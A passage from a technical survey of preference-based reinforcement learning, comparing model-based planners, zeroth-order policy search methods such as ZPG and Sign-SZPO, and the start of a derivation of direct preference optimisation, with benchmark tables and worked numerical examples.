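2. Predict the trajectory that follows each sequence, and score it with the learned reward plus a bonus for unfamiliar states.
3. Keep the best sequences, the elites, and move the distribution's mean and spread to theirs.
4. Repeat a few times, carry out the first action of the final mean, and plan again from the new state.

The discarded sequences supply pairs of trajectories for the judge to compare. Early iterations produce poor, varied trajectories and later iterations produce better ones, so mixing the two avoids pairs that look alike. From this pool, the learner picks the pairs with the highest information gain, as the planners with known dynamics do. The robot never has to execute the trajectories that the judge compares.

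The learner can also use the learned dynamics to get more from demonstrations. It simulates imitations of a few recorded runs, adds more and more random actions, and assumes that noisier imitations are worse. This produces a first set of comparisons without using a judge or moving the robot.

In a two-dimensional maze, with 60 comparisons per method, the model-based learner reached the goal in all 16 tests after 30 training trajectories, while PEBBLE needed 200. With two demonstrations, the model-based learner needed 18. These counts exclude earlier exploration, which took 1,000 trajectories for the dynamics model and 150 for PEBBLE, so the totals without demonstrations are 1,030 and 350. The exploration does not depend on preferences, so both methods can reuse it for later users. On these figures, both methods would have used 1,150 trajectories after five users, and the model-based learner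 would use fewer in total beyond that.

The results differed when the learner saw the maze only as images. With 1,000 comparisons and 2,800 trajectories in total, the model-based learner succeeded in 25% of tests, or 69% with ten demonstrations. PEBBLE, which Liu and colleagues had to adapt to images, never succeeded in 8,300 trajectories. In a third task, a robot arm had to scratch an itch. With 80 comparisons, the model-based learner earned an average reward of −26.9 and PEBBLE earned −46.1, but the model-based learner again needed far more exploration beforehand, with 2,500 trajectories against PEBBLE's 150.

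### Planning towards what the models do not know

*UBP2* does without the separate exploration phase. It learns dynamics, rewards and values together from the first step, and plans so as to improve all of them. For each of the three it trains an ensemble, a set of neural networks that see the same kind of data but start from different random weights. Where the networks disagree, the learner lacks experience. The planner scores an imagined trajectory of $H$ steps as

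$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \left[\hat r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda_r \sigma_r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda_d \sigma_d(s_t,a_t)\right] + \gamma^H \left[\hat Q(s_H,a_H) + \lambda_q \sigma_q(s_H,a_H)\right]$$

Here $\hat r$ and $\hat Q$ are the average predictions for reward and value, and $\sigma_r$, $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_q$ measure uncertainty about reward, dynamics and value. The value term accounts for rewards beyond the planning horizon. The learner adjusts the weights $\lambda$ automatically.

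Suppose one plan has a predicted return of 5 and a total bonus of 0.2, and another has a predicted return of 4.5 and a total bonus of 1. The planner chooses the second. Even if that plan turns out badly, the learner gains data about the region it visited, the networks' predictions there converge, and the bonus shrinks.

The planner searches with the cross-entropy method, using 512 action sequences, 64 elites and six iterations. With a horizon of seven steps, it predicts about 21,500 steps for each action it chooses. The planner runs only while comparisons are available. After that, a policy network that has been learning alongside the planner chooses each action in a single pass.

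To choose its questions, the learner scores pairs of ten-step clips drawn from all its past behaviour. Each reward network $m$ gives a probability $p_m$ that the first clip wins, and the pair's score is the mean of these probabilities plus their standard deviation. If all five networks in an ensemble give probabilities near 1, the score is about 1. If four give probabilities near 1 and the fifth gives one near 0, the score is about 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. The rule therefore favours pairs on which a minority of networks disagrees with a confident majority. The formula depends only on the difference between the two clips, so two bad clips can score as well as two good ones, although the paper describes the rule as a preference for clips with high predicted reward.

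### What the regret bound leaves out

*UBP2* also has a regret bound. It assumes that the true dynamics and reward are continuous and have limited complexity under known kernels, that the reward is bounded, and that the planner always finds the best plan. It further assumes that the uncertainty about values is proportional to the accumulated uncertainty about dynamics and rewards. After $N$ episodes, the regret is at most of the order of

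$$H^3\sqrt{N}\left(\Gamma_d^{3/2} + \Gamma_r^{3/2}\right) + e_N$$

where $\Gamma_d$ and $\Gamma_r$ measure how much $N$ episodes can still reveal about the dynamics and the reward, and $e_N$ is the accumulated error of the value estimates. For very smooth functions, $\Gamma$ grows only logarithmically or as a power of the logarithm. For Matérn kernels it grows so fast that average regret shrinks only if the smoothness $\nu$ exceeds the number of dimensions of state and action together. With the common choice $\nu = 2.5$, this rules out anything above two dimensions.

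The bound also assumes that the reward model is learned from noisy observations of the reward itself, but the learner receives only comparisons. The bound therefore cannot be used to determine how many comparisons to collect. The paper acknowledges this gap, and that its neural ensembles may not be as well calibrated as the models in the proof.

### Results on Meta-World

The evidence for the method comes from ten tasks in Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated arm manipulates household objects. The baselines include two model-free methods, RUNE, which adds a bonus for disagreement among reward networks, and MRN, which tunes the reward according to how well the resulting value function performs. Another baseline is the method's own planner without its uncertainty bonuses or its way of choosing questions. Each run lasted a million environment steps. The scores are success rates averaged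 over all of training, so methods that succeed early score higher, and the scores understate final performance.

| Task | Comparisons | UBP2 | Planner without uncertainty | RUNE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Close | 500 | 97.8 | 95.6 | 91.5 | 94.2 |
| Window Close | 500 | 93.1 | 74.7 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| Handle Press | 1,000 | 93.4 | 90.8 | 84.5 | 81.5 |
| Coffee Button | 1,000 | 86.2 | 75.3 | 90.4 | 87.7 |
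| Faucet Open | 2,000 | 89.5 | 83.6 | 83.1 | 80.1 |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 70.7 | 61.5 | 41.7 | 48.2 |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 56.1 | 65.6 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 36.4 | 1.1 | 35.5 | 28.3 |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 77.7 | 43.7 | 35.9 | 38.1 |
| Hammer | 10,000 | 29.9 | 14.8 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| Average | | 76.1 | 62.6 | 60.8 | 61.6 |

The plain planner is hardly better on average than the model-free methods, so learned dynamics alone explain little of UBP2's lead. Most of the lead comes from how the learner explores and which questions it asks. Removing the dynamics bonus lowered the average to 69.8, and removing its method of choosing questions lowered it to 69.3. The average was still 75.5 without the reward bonus, so uncertainty about the judge's preferences contributed almost nothing to the planning score. These partial versions had five runs per task, and the full system had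 10 to 15.

UBP2's planning horizon needed separate tuning for each task. On Sweep Into, lengthening it from 7 to 11 steps cut the score from 36.4 to 15.0, which would have put UBP2 behind both model-free methods. UBP2's advantage over model-free methods also depends on compact observations such as joint positions. When the observations were only images, the model-free baseline outperformed UBP2 on one of two tasks, which involved a running robot.

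The uncertainty bonus is useful for collecting data, but penalising uncertainty during testing is not a safe default. When the planner did this, success on Drawer Open fell from 77.7 to 30.8.

### Comparisons that train the dynamics

In all these systems the judge's answers train the reward, while recorded transitions train the dynamics. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses comparisons to train the dynamics as well. It starts from the observation that people easily notice impossible movements. If a planner's dynamics model wrongly lets a robot pass through a wall, the planner will use that shortcut. A judge who compares results may prefer the shortcut because it reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven. The judge should therefore say which trajectory is more realistic, regardless of how useful it is.

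The dynamics model $\hat P$ gives each trajectory a log-likelihood, and this takes the place of the return in the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\ell(\tau) = \sum_t \log \hat P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Training on the judgements raises the probability of the realistic transitions and lowers that of the others. In every experiment the trajectories were a single step long, so each judgement was about which of two next states was more plausible. A program that knew the true next state made the judgements.

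The method works on small grid puzzles, but it took about a million comparisons to match or beat the accuracy that ordinary training reached with 1,000 recorded transitions. Repairing an existing model takes fewer. RENEW mainly collects comparisons about states where an ensemble of models disagrees, and 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions in a 10 × 10 maze from 87.6% to 97.2%. Comparisons about randomly chosen states raised it to 93.2%. A maze of that size has at most 400 combinations of cell and move, so 1,600 comparisons average at least four for each.

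Comparisons at random states can make a model less accurate. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 such comparisons increased the prediction error from 0.038 to 0.043 because the model lost some of what it had learned. When RENEW selected the states, the error fell to 0.026.

On a grid, two candidate predictions for the next state usually fall on different squares. If one puts the agent one square to the right and the other puts it inside a wall, a judge can easily choose between them, and the choice often identifies the true next state exactly. In a continuous space, the model predicts a normal distribution, and both candidates tend to lie close to its mean. Suppose an object's true next position is 0.30 and the candidates are 0.47 and 0.52. The judge picks 0.47, which shows only that the true position is below the midpoint, 0.495. A recorded transition would have given 0.30.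 As the model improves, its distribution narrows and the candidates become too close for a person to tell apart.

The continuous experiments reflect this difficulty. On the car in the valley, which has only two state variables, training with comparisons gave an error four times as large as training with transitions, though both were tiny. On the acrobot, both errors were about 15.6. This is weak evidence that comparisons can train continuous dynamics, since a model that had seen just five transitions had an error of 39.5, though Bhamidipaty and colleagues take it as confirmation. Choosing questions by disagreement also stopped helping. With 100,000 pairwise comparisons, the acrobot error was 15.1 with random questions and 18.6 with RENEW's. None of the experiments trained a policy in the repaired model, so they show that predictions improved, but not that a planner can no longer exploit the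 model's errors.

### An hour of human judgement

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, tested the model-based approach with people, using a racing game in which the car's only input is images. The system learned the game's dynamics from 600 recorded drives, some with deliberate mistakes. A user then drove for about five minutes inside the learned simulator, sometimes leaving the road on purpose, and compared 500 pairs of clips from these drives. The system then used the learned dynamics and reward to plan the car's actions.

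Comparing two clips took the user 7.1 seconds on average, so 500 comparisons took about an hour. The user could also say whether a clip was unsafe, which added less than a second per pair. The reward model then treated a preference for safety reasons as certain and any other preference as 75% certain. Over ten test drives, the version with safety reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than the versions without reasons, but earned a significantly lower return than the best of them. A model-free learner with the game's true reward achieved the highest return, about 2,800, but it spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

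Letting the user produce the clips also saved time. ReQueST, an earlier method that computes informative trajectories by gradient-based optimisation, took over three minutes to produce each 50-step clip. Its safest version needed 75 clips, so the user would have waited four hours.

### The routes compared

The table covers the experiments above. "Scripted" means that a program made the comparisons from a known reward or known dynamics.

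| System | Comparisons | Use of the environment | Main computation | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | 16–41 | Up to 12,500–75,000 steps | Least squares and a flexible policy fit in each round | Scripted |
| RUNE and MRN | 500–10,000 | 1 million steps | Repeated network updates; one policy call per action | Scripted |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 100 per earlier task, none on the new one | Online training on the new task | As PEBBLE, plus matching pairs across tasks | People on earlier tasks |
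| Liu and colleagues | 60–1,000 | 1,000–2,500 trajectories for the dynamics, plus 8–800 | Planning at every step | Scripted, without errors |
| *UBP2* | 500–10,000 | 1 million steps | About 21,500 predicted steps per action or more, until comparisons run out | Scripted |
| Kazantzidis and colleagues | 500 | 600 recorded drives | Training an image model, then planning during each drive | People |
| Bhamidipaty and colleagues | 1,600 to repair a maze model, about 1 million from scratch | 500 recorded transitions per network for the repair, none from scratch | Repeated training of an ensemble | Scripted |

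Only RUNE, MRN and UBP2 were tested on the same tasks with the same budgets, and in those tests the model-based method learned faster but needed more computation. At 7.1 seconds per comparison, a person would need about 20 hours to make the 10,000 comparisons for the hammer task, and nearly 2,000 hours to make a million.

Scripted labels are easy to produce and repeat, so they suit comparisons between optimisers, but they cannot show whether people can answer the questions. A program can rank two ten-step clips that differ only slightly, whereas the labellers in Bakshi and Bose's drawer experiment often called such pairs ties, and those were the pairs the planner needed. Liu and colleagues partly allowed for this by letting their program skip close calls. A script that ranks clips by summing the hidden reward also makes the return model of preferences true by construction, although Knox and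 colleagues found that another model predicts people's choices better.

A scripted judge may not be possible for imagined image trajectories. Kazantzidis and colleagues point out that the game's reward function, which depends on the real state of the game, has no counterpart in the learned simulator, so they had to ask people to judge instead.

They simulated mistakes by altering some of the users' answers. When they changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both cars stayed on the road, the version with safety reasons performed only slightly worse, while the versions without them performed much worse. When they altered answers about pairs in which a car had left the road, even the version with reasons broke down once more than 15% were wrong. The effect of an error rate therefore depends on which comparisons people get wrong, and testing with a program that errs at random cannot show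 this.

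## Can a policy be improved from comparisons without a reward or transition model?

Black-box policy search can improve a policy without fitting a reward or dynamics model, whereas the systems in the previous section first fit one or both. The learner changes its policy's parameters, runs the old and new versions, and moves towards the one whose trajectory the judge prefers.

These numbers can vary continuously even where states and actions are discrete. In the two-action example, a single parameter θ can set the probability $p$ of taking "Risky":

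$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}, \qquad V(\theta) = 1.5 + 0.3\,p$$

Although the choice between the main road and the short cut is discrete, policies can vary continuously between "always Safe" and "always Risky", and raising θ slightly raises the value slightly. A policy for a taxi choosing among three turns at each of 20 junctions needs 60 such parameters, and a small neural network for a robot has thousands.

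The states may also be continuous or partly hidden, and the return need not be a sum over steps, because the learner uses only comparisons of finished trajectories. However, the learner has to keep running new trajectories, and a comparison does not show which action was responsible for the result.

### Evolution with statistical races

Busa-Fekete and others treated each policy as one option in a dueling bandit. As Wirth and colleagues describe the method, the learner keeps a set of candidate policies and repeats three steps:

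1. Run two candidates from the same starting state and ask which trajectory is better.
2. Use confidence bounds on the win rates to decide which two candidates to run next, until the ranking is clear enough.
3. Create new candidates that are more likely to produce preferred trajectories, and start again.

This method requires no features and no assumption about the shape of the judge's errors, but it requires many comparisons because the learner cannot reuse old ones for new candidates. In the two-action example, "Safe" beats "Risky" in 57.6% of comparisons. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the learner needs about 320 comparisons to establish with 95% confidence that "Safe" wins more than half the time. It then keeps "Safe", even though "Safe" has the lower value.

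### Reusing old comparisons

Wilson and others (2012) let every comparison count for every policy. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over policies, draws two, runs both from the same state and asks for a judgement. A policy $\pi$ becomes more probable if its own trajectories $\tau^\pi$ resemble the preferred trajectory more than the rejected one:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid \pi) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[d(\tau_2,\tau^\pi)] - \mathbb{E}[d(\tau_1,\tau^\pi)]}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

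Here $d$ is a distance between trajectories, $\sigma$ allows for errors, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The designer has to supply the distance, and Wirth and colleagues note that Euclidean distance works poorly when states have many dimensions. The distance also measures how similar trajectories are rather than how valuable they are. If the taxi's three possible trips are equally far apart, many comparisons of "Safe" with "Risky" lead this method to "Safe" when $\sigma$ is large, but to a policy that takes "Risky" about 63% of the time when $\sigma$ is small.

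*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) fits a return to the comparisons, but bases it on the robot's behaviour rather than the policy's parameters. A small change to a neural network's weights can make a robot turn left at an obstacle instead of right, making the rest of the run entirely different. The method therefore groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each trajectory by the share of time it spends in each cluster. The learned return is a weighted sum of these shares. In each round, the robot demonstrates one new policy, the expert compares it with the best so far, and the learner refits the weights and searches for the next policy to show.

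That search favours candidates that might be much better than the current best. The learner scores each candidate by taking the value of whichever is better, the candidate or the current best, and averaging it over all weights that fit the comparisons. Suppose half of these weights put a candidate 3 above the current best and the other half put it 3 below. Its score is then 1.5 above the current best, so the learner ranks it over a candidate that is certainly better by 1. Akrour and colleagues report that a couple of dozen comparisons were enough to learn competent policies for the car in the valley and for simulated cancer treatment. The judge makes few comparisons, but the learner must run each candidate to observe how it behaves.

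### Seven numbers for a handover

If behaviour changes smoothly with the parameters, the learner can predict the score directly from them. Preferential Bayesian optimisation does this with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. It predicts similar scores for similar parameters and measures how uncertain each prediction is. Akrour and colleagues describe an early application in which a user compares computer-generated images, and the system next shows the image with the highest expected improvement over the best one so far.

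In *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016) taught a robot arm to hand a water bottle to someone walking past. Of the controller's seven adjustable numbers, four set the stiffness of the arm, one set how the fingers release, and two set the distances at which the arm starts and stops tracking the person's hand. The policy was a normal distribution over these numbers, and its mean depended on the speed of the person's hand. After a handover, the person either rated it from 1 to 10 or said whether it was better than another. People mostly used ratings for very good or very bad handovers.

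The learner first updated the policy after 40 handovers, then after every ten more. Because the Gaussian process could score settings the robot had never tried, the learner used artificial samples for these updates and limited how far each one could move the policy. Over five repetitions of the experiment, the average score rose from about 6.8 to about 8. The arm learned to rotate more easily, with a rotational stiffness of 1.29 instead of 2.75 newton-metres per radian, and to give way more when the person moved fast.

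The scores are the model's own estimates, fitted to the feedback. Kupcsik and colleagues tested one object with a few people and did not compare their method with another. The result shows that direct search is feasible on a physical robot when engineers have first reduced the controller to a few meaningful numbers. As Akrour and colleagues note, Bayesian methods of this kind hardly scale to continuous spaces with many dimensions.

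### From a comparison to a direction

With thousands of parameters, the learner can give up predicting scores everywhere and look only for a direction that leads uphill from the current policy. This amounts to a dueling bandit with continuously many options, where each duel is between the present policy and a close neighbour. If the value is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate, then for a small step $\mu$ in direction $v$

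$$V(\theta + \mu v) - V(\theta) \approx \mu\, \nabla V(\theta) \cdot v$$

The sign of the difference shows whether moving along $v$ or $-v$ increases the value. This would be enough to improve the policy if an error-free judge could compare the values themselves. The analysis in *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) implies that about $Hd/\varepsilon^2$ such comparisons reduce the gradient's length to $\varepsilon$, for $d$ parameters and returns of at most $H$. If the value is concave, a point where the gradient is zero is the best policy. Otherwise, it may be only a local maximum, or not a maximum at all.

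The average return can change smoothly with the policy's parameters even though the robot may suddenly turn the other way, provided the policy chooses actions at random and the parameters change the probabilities gradually. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive a limit on how fast the gradient can change. The limit grows with the square of the effective horizon, so lengthening the horizon from 10 steps to 100 makes it 100 times as large. In long tasks, the linear approximation may therefore hold only for very small changes to the parameters.

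Some methods rank several perturbed policies at once, which gives more information per query. Zhang and Ying (2024) write in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* that one such method, by Tang and others, assumes that the ranking reflects the policies' true values without error. But a passenger, for example, judges individual trips rather than policies, and chance affects every trip, so the ranking can be wrong.

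### Why winning more often is not enough

"Risky" has the higher value but wins only 42.4% of comparisons, so a learner that maximises the win rate chooses "Safe". Converting this overall rate into a difference in return gives $\log(0.424/0.576)$, or −0.30, which still favours "Safe".

The learner recovers the true lead of "Risky", 0.3 × 4.5 − 0.7 × 1.5 = +0.30, if it converts each pair's preference probability back into a lead and then averages. The logistic curve flattens out at the top, so a lead of 4.5 gives a win probability only a little higher than a lead of 2 would. The conversion recovers the full size of the lead, but only if the learner applies it before averaging the lucky trips with the unlucky ones.

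To do so, the learner needs a separate probability for every pair of trips, and so several judgements of each pair. A single judgement gives a frequency of 0 or 1, which converts to an infinite difference. If the learner limits every converted difference to ±6, the largest possible in this example, the average estimate with one judgement per pair is −0.91, and the learner still chooses "Safe". The average estimate rises to −0.24 with five judgements per pair and to +0.25 with ten.

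### A policy gradient from repeated judgements

Zhang and Ying built their 2024 algorithm, ZPG, on this conversion. "Zeroth-order" means that the learner estimates a gradient from differences in value, without differentiating anything. Each update has five steps:

1. Draw a random direction $v$ of length 1 and form a perturbed policy with parameters $\theta + \mu v$.
2. Run the current and the perturbed policy $N$ times each, which gives $N$ pairs of trajectories.
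3. Ask $M$ people to judge each pair, and record the share $p_n$ who prefer the perturbed policy's trajectory. Limit $p_n$ so that it stays away from 0 and 1.
4. Convert each share with the inverse preference curve $\sigma^{-1}$ and estimate the gradient as
$$\hat g = \frac{d}{\mu}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sigma^{-1}(p_n)\right) v$$
5. Move the parameters a small distance along $\hat g$.

The factor $d$ compensates for testing only one of $d$ directions. The preference curve can be any known increasing function with a well-behaved inverse, so the judge doesn't have to follow the Bradley–Terry model. A variant that changes only a few parameters at a time has the same guarantee.

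The perturbation size, $\mu$, must be large enough to produce a detectable change in value but small enough to give an accurate slope. Suppose the taxi takes "Risky" half the time and the perturbation raises this to 51%. The value rises by 0.003, while the returns of two independent trips typically differ by about 2.8. Even if the learner could read the returns exactly, it would need about 3.4 million pairs before the difference reached two standard errors. If the perturbation instead raised the probability from 40% to 60%, the learner would need only about 8,400 pairs. But if $\mu$ is too large, the value no longer follows a straight line between the two policies, and the estimated slope is wrong.

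### What the guarantee costs

After $T$ updates, Zhang and Ying pick one of the policies visited at random. If the value is smooth and $M$ is at least of the order of $H^2$, its expected squared gradient is at most of the order of

$$\frac{dH}{T} + d^2\left(\frac{\log M}{M}\right)^{1/2} + \frac{d^{3/2}H}{N^{1/2}}$$

The three terms come from the limited number of updates, the limited number of judges per pair, and chance differences between trajectories. To bring the squared gradient below ε, the learner needs on the order of $d^8H^3/\varepsilon^5$ judgements, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For the taxi, with d = 60 parameters, H = 5 steps and ε = 0.1, this is about $2 \times 10^{21}$. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the number of judgements by 256.

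A small gradient is also weak evidence of a good policy. The slope of the taxi's value is $0.3\,p(1-p)$, so a policy that takes "Risky" only 1% of the time has a squared gradient of about 0.000009. It counts as nearly stationary although it loses almost the full 0.3. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that their guarantee is local and that the algorithm has no exploration strategy.

The zeroth-order method was tested on a 5 × 5 grid with random rewards, where each move went in the opposite direction with probability 0.4. Each update used 1,000 pairs of trajectories and 1,000 simulated judges per pair, for a total of a million judgements. The final policy had an average return of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for PPO with a learned reward, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons using a formula that assumes deterministic transitions,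 scored −4.13. A version of it that kept collecting new data scored 1.71. With 100 judges per pair and a different preference curve, the zeroth-order methods still had the highest returns, but their policies fluctuated more during training.

### Judges with an unknown curve

ZPG requires a known preference curve. Zhang and Ying's 2025 algorithm, Sign-SZPO, requires only that the curve rise with the difference in return and be symmetric between the two options. It takes a majority vote over the comparisons and moves a fixed distance along $v$ or $-v$, depending on which policy won.

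Without the conversion, the problem of "Safe" and "Risky" recurs. The 2025 paper gives a similar example, in which one policy always earns 1 and the other usually gambles on a 20% chance of earning 5. If the judge never errs, the gambling policy wins most comparisons only when its value is higher by more than 0.375. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, the difference must exceed 0.277.

Zhang and Ying address this by showing the judge batches of trajectories and asking which batch is better on average. In the two-action example, "Risky" wins 42% of comparisons between single trips, 52% between batches of two and 55% between batches of five. Averaging within each batch removes some of the randomness before the curve can distort it. The judge must do this averaging, and Zhang and Ying concede that people may be unable to do it for large batches.

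The experiments compared both algorithms with three others on two simulated robots, using a policy network with about 6,000 parameters. All methods started from a policy that imitated an expert. Each of the 1,000 updates used one pair of trajectories, which 101 simulated judges compared. The judges' choice probabilities followed either a logistic curve or a straight line. All methods except Sign-SZPO and evolution assumed the logistic curve. The table gives the average final return over 50 runs.

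| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, straight line | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Evolution, keeping the winner | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Online direct preference optimisation | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Learned reward with PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

A thousand random directions cannot span a space of 6,000 parameters, so the algorithms did far better than their bounds suggest. The experiment favoured them in two ways. The transitions are almost deterministic, which removes most of the randomness that the 3.4 million pairs had to average out. The learned reward came only from comparisons of the starting policy's trajectories, and PPO then led the robot to behaviour that those comparisons did not cover. The baselines did not include systems such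 as PEBBLE, which keep collecting comparisons of new behaviour.

Zhang and Ying argue that ZPG still works with the wrong curve because its estimates have the right sign. This holds when transitions are close to deterministic, but with stochastic transitions the wrong curve can reverse the sign, as happened with the normal and logistic models in the earlier example when the crossing was open 27% of the time. Still, Sign-SZPO did about as well as the best alternatives in a stochastic grid, even with single trajectories, so gambles as lopsided as "Risky" may not have mattered much there.

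### Less noise from the same trips

Chen and colleagues reduced the noise in the gradient estimate. They replaced the limits on extreme frequencies with a straight-line extension of the inverse curve, which cuts the average error of a converted difference from order $1/\sqrt{M}$ to order $1/M$. They also gave each pair of trajectories its own random direction, so that the estimate settles around the true gradient as $N$ grows. With one shared direction, the estimate would recover only the gradient's component along that direction, even if every judgement were perfect.

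Their other change is to run both policies of a pair with the same random numbers, so the two trajectories coincide until the policies choose different actions. When the taxi's probability of taking "Risky" rises from 50% to 51%, the two trips differ in only 1% of pairs, and the number of pairs needed falls from 3.4 million to about 34,000. This works in a simulator, or in a language model where the only randomness is the choice of words. It doesn't work for real taxi trips, because nobody can repeat a trip with the same police and the same goods train.

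The table expresses the guarantees in common terms, without constants and logarithms.

| Method | Trajectories | Judgements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | $H^3d^4/\varepsilon^6$ | $H^3d^8/\varepsilon^{10}$ | Gradient of length ε |
| Sign-SZPO | $H^3d^5/\varepsilon^{10}$ | $Hd^3/\varepsilon^6$, each of two batches | Gradient of length ε |
| Chen and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon^6 + d^3/\varepsilon^5$ | $1/\varepsilon^8 + d^5/\varepsilon^7$ | Close to the best safe policy, under further assumptions |

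Chen and colleagues emphasise that their leading terms do not depend on the number of parameters, $d$. For judgements, however, the term without $d$ is larger only if the accuracy ε is below $1/d^5$. With 60 parameters, that threshold is about one in a billion, so in practice the term with $d$ is still larger.

Chen and colleagues mainly aimed to keep learning safe, since a search that runs perturbed policies may run dangerous ones. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) had already added judgements of whether a single trajectory is harmless, but such methods can break the safety limit before they converge. Chen and colleagues' algorithm starts from a safe policy and takes shorter steps near the limit. With high probability, every policy it runs is safe, including the perturbed ones. In their experiments it never crossed the limit,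 while a primal-dual baseline crossed it repeatedly but came closer to the best reward. Another extension, *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), applies the same kind of estimate to networks of learners.

### When ignoring time costs too many trials

All these methods treat a trajectory as a single event. Suppose a better turn at one junction adds 0.05 to the return of a 30-step trip, and every step adds noise with a variance of 1. The difference between two trips then has a variance of 60, and the learner needs 96,000 pairs to detect the improvement at two standard errors, even if it observes the returns themselves. A learner that knew the value of each following state would have to average out the noise from only one step, which takes 3,200 pairs. The disadvantage of searching over whole trajectories without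 using this structure grows with the length of the task.

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) improves a policy from comparisons without fitting a reward or value function. The learner cuts trajectories into segments of $L$ steps and collects repeated comparisons of random pairs, whose segments may start in different states. As in ZPG, it converts how often each segment is preferred into an estimated difference between the two. It then raises or lowers the probabilities of the actions in each segment by a limited amount. Because each parameter's effect on the action probabilities is known, the learner can compute an update direction for all the parameters without perturbing them at random.

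A short segment leaves out its consequences, so the judge has to add an estimate of how the current policy will do afterwards. If this estimate is off by at most $\nu$, and the judge views $N$ steps in all, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{L}{N}\,\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right)^{1/2} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where γ is the discount factor. Shorter segments give more comparisons and reduce the first term, while longer ones depend less on the judge's foresight. In tests with HalfCheetah, the best length increased with the number of steps the judge could view, as the formula predicts.

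On three simulated robots, ZPG's average reward per step fell as episodes became longer, while SP3O's rose on two and stayed level on the third. With the longest episodes, SP3O's best version outperformed ZPG and two other methods on all three robots. Each algorithm made 100 updates from a random starting policy, with ten trajectories per update.

Both methods used the same number of trajectories, but SP3O received far more feedback. For an episode of 1,000 steps, ZPG received 25 pairs per update, while SP3O with 20-step segments received 2,250, and the simulated judges gave 50 verdicts on each pair. The program that judged a segment also had access to the actual return from the rest of the run, which a person watching only 20 steps could not know. Assmus and colleagues restrict the method to cases where feedback is easy to obtain.

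The fall in ZPG's performance is still informative because the same algorithm had done well on HalfCheetah with 1,000-step episodes in the 2025 experiments. In those experiments, it started from a policy that imitated an expert and made ten times as many updates.

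## When can stored comparisons train a policy directly?

Zeroth-order methods need new trajectories for every update. A learner with only stored comparisons can instead treat its policy's probabilities as scores and adjust them until they predict the judgements, much as logistic regression adjusts reward weights. The best-known such method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and others introduced for language models in 2023. Its derivation relies on a property of text that many other environments lack.

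### Text as an environment

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt and all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The episode ends when the model outputs an end marker. A judge then compares two complete answers to the same prompt.

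The states are discrete, but there are far too many to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. The transitions are simple and known in advance, since adding "bridge" to "turn left at the" always gives "turn left at the bridge". After the prompt, all the randomness comes from the learner's choice of tokens.

### DPO in one step

Treat the whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a single action. The older approach fits a reward $r(x,y)$ to the comparisons and then looks for the policy that maximises

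$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before preference training. Here β sets the strength of this penalty. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

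where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and one has a reward higher by 1, the best policy favours it by 2.7 to 1 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 to 1 when β is 0.1.

The learner cannot compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible answer. But solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

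and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

$$L(\pi) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function. The learner minimises this loss over the stored comparisons. It needs no reward network and generates no new answers.

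### DPO over many steps

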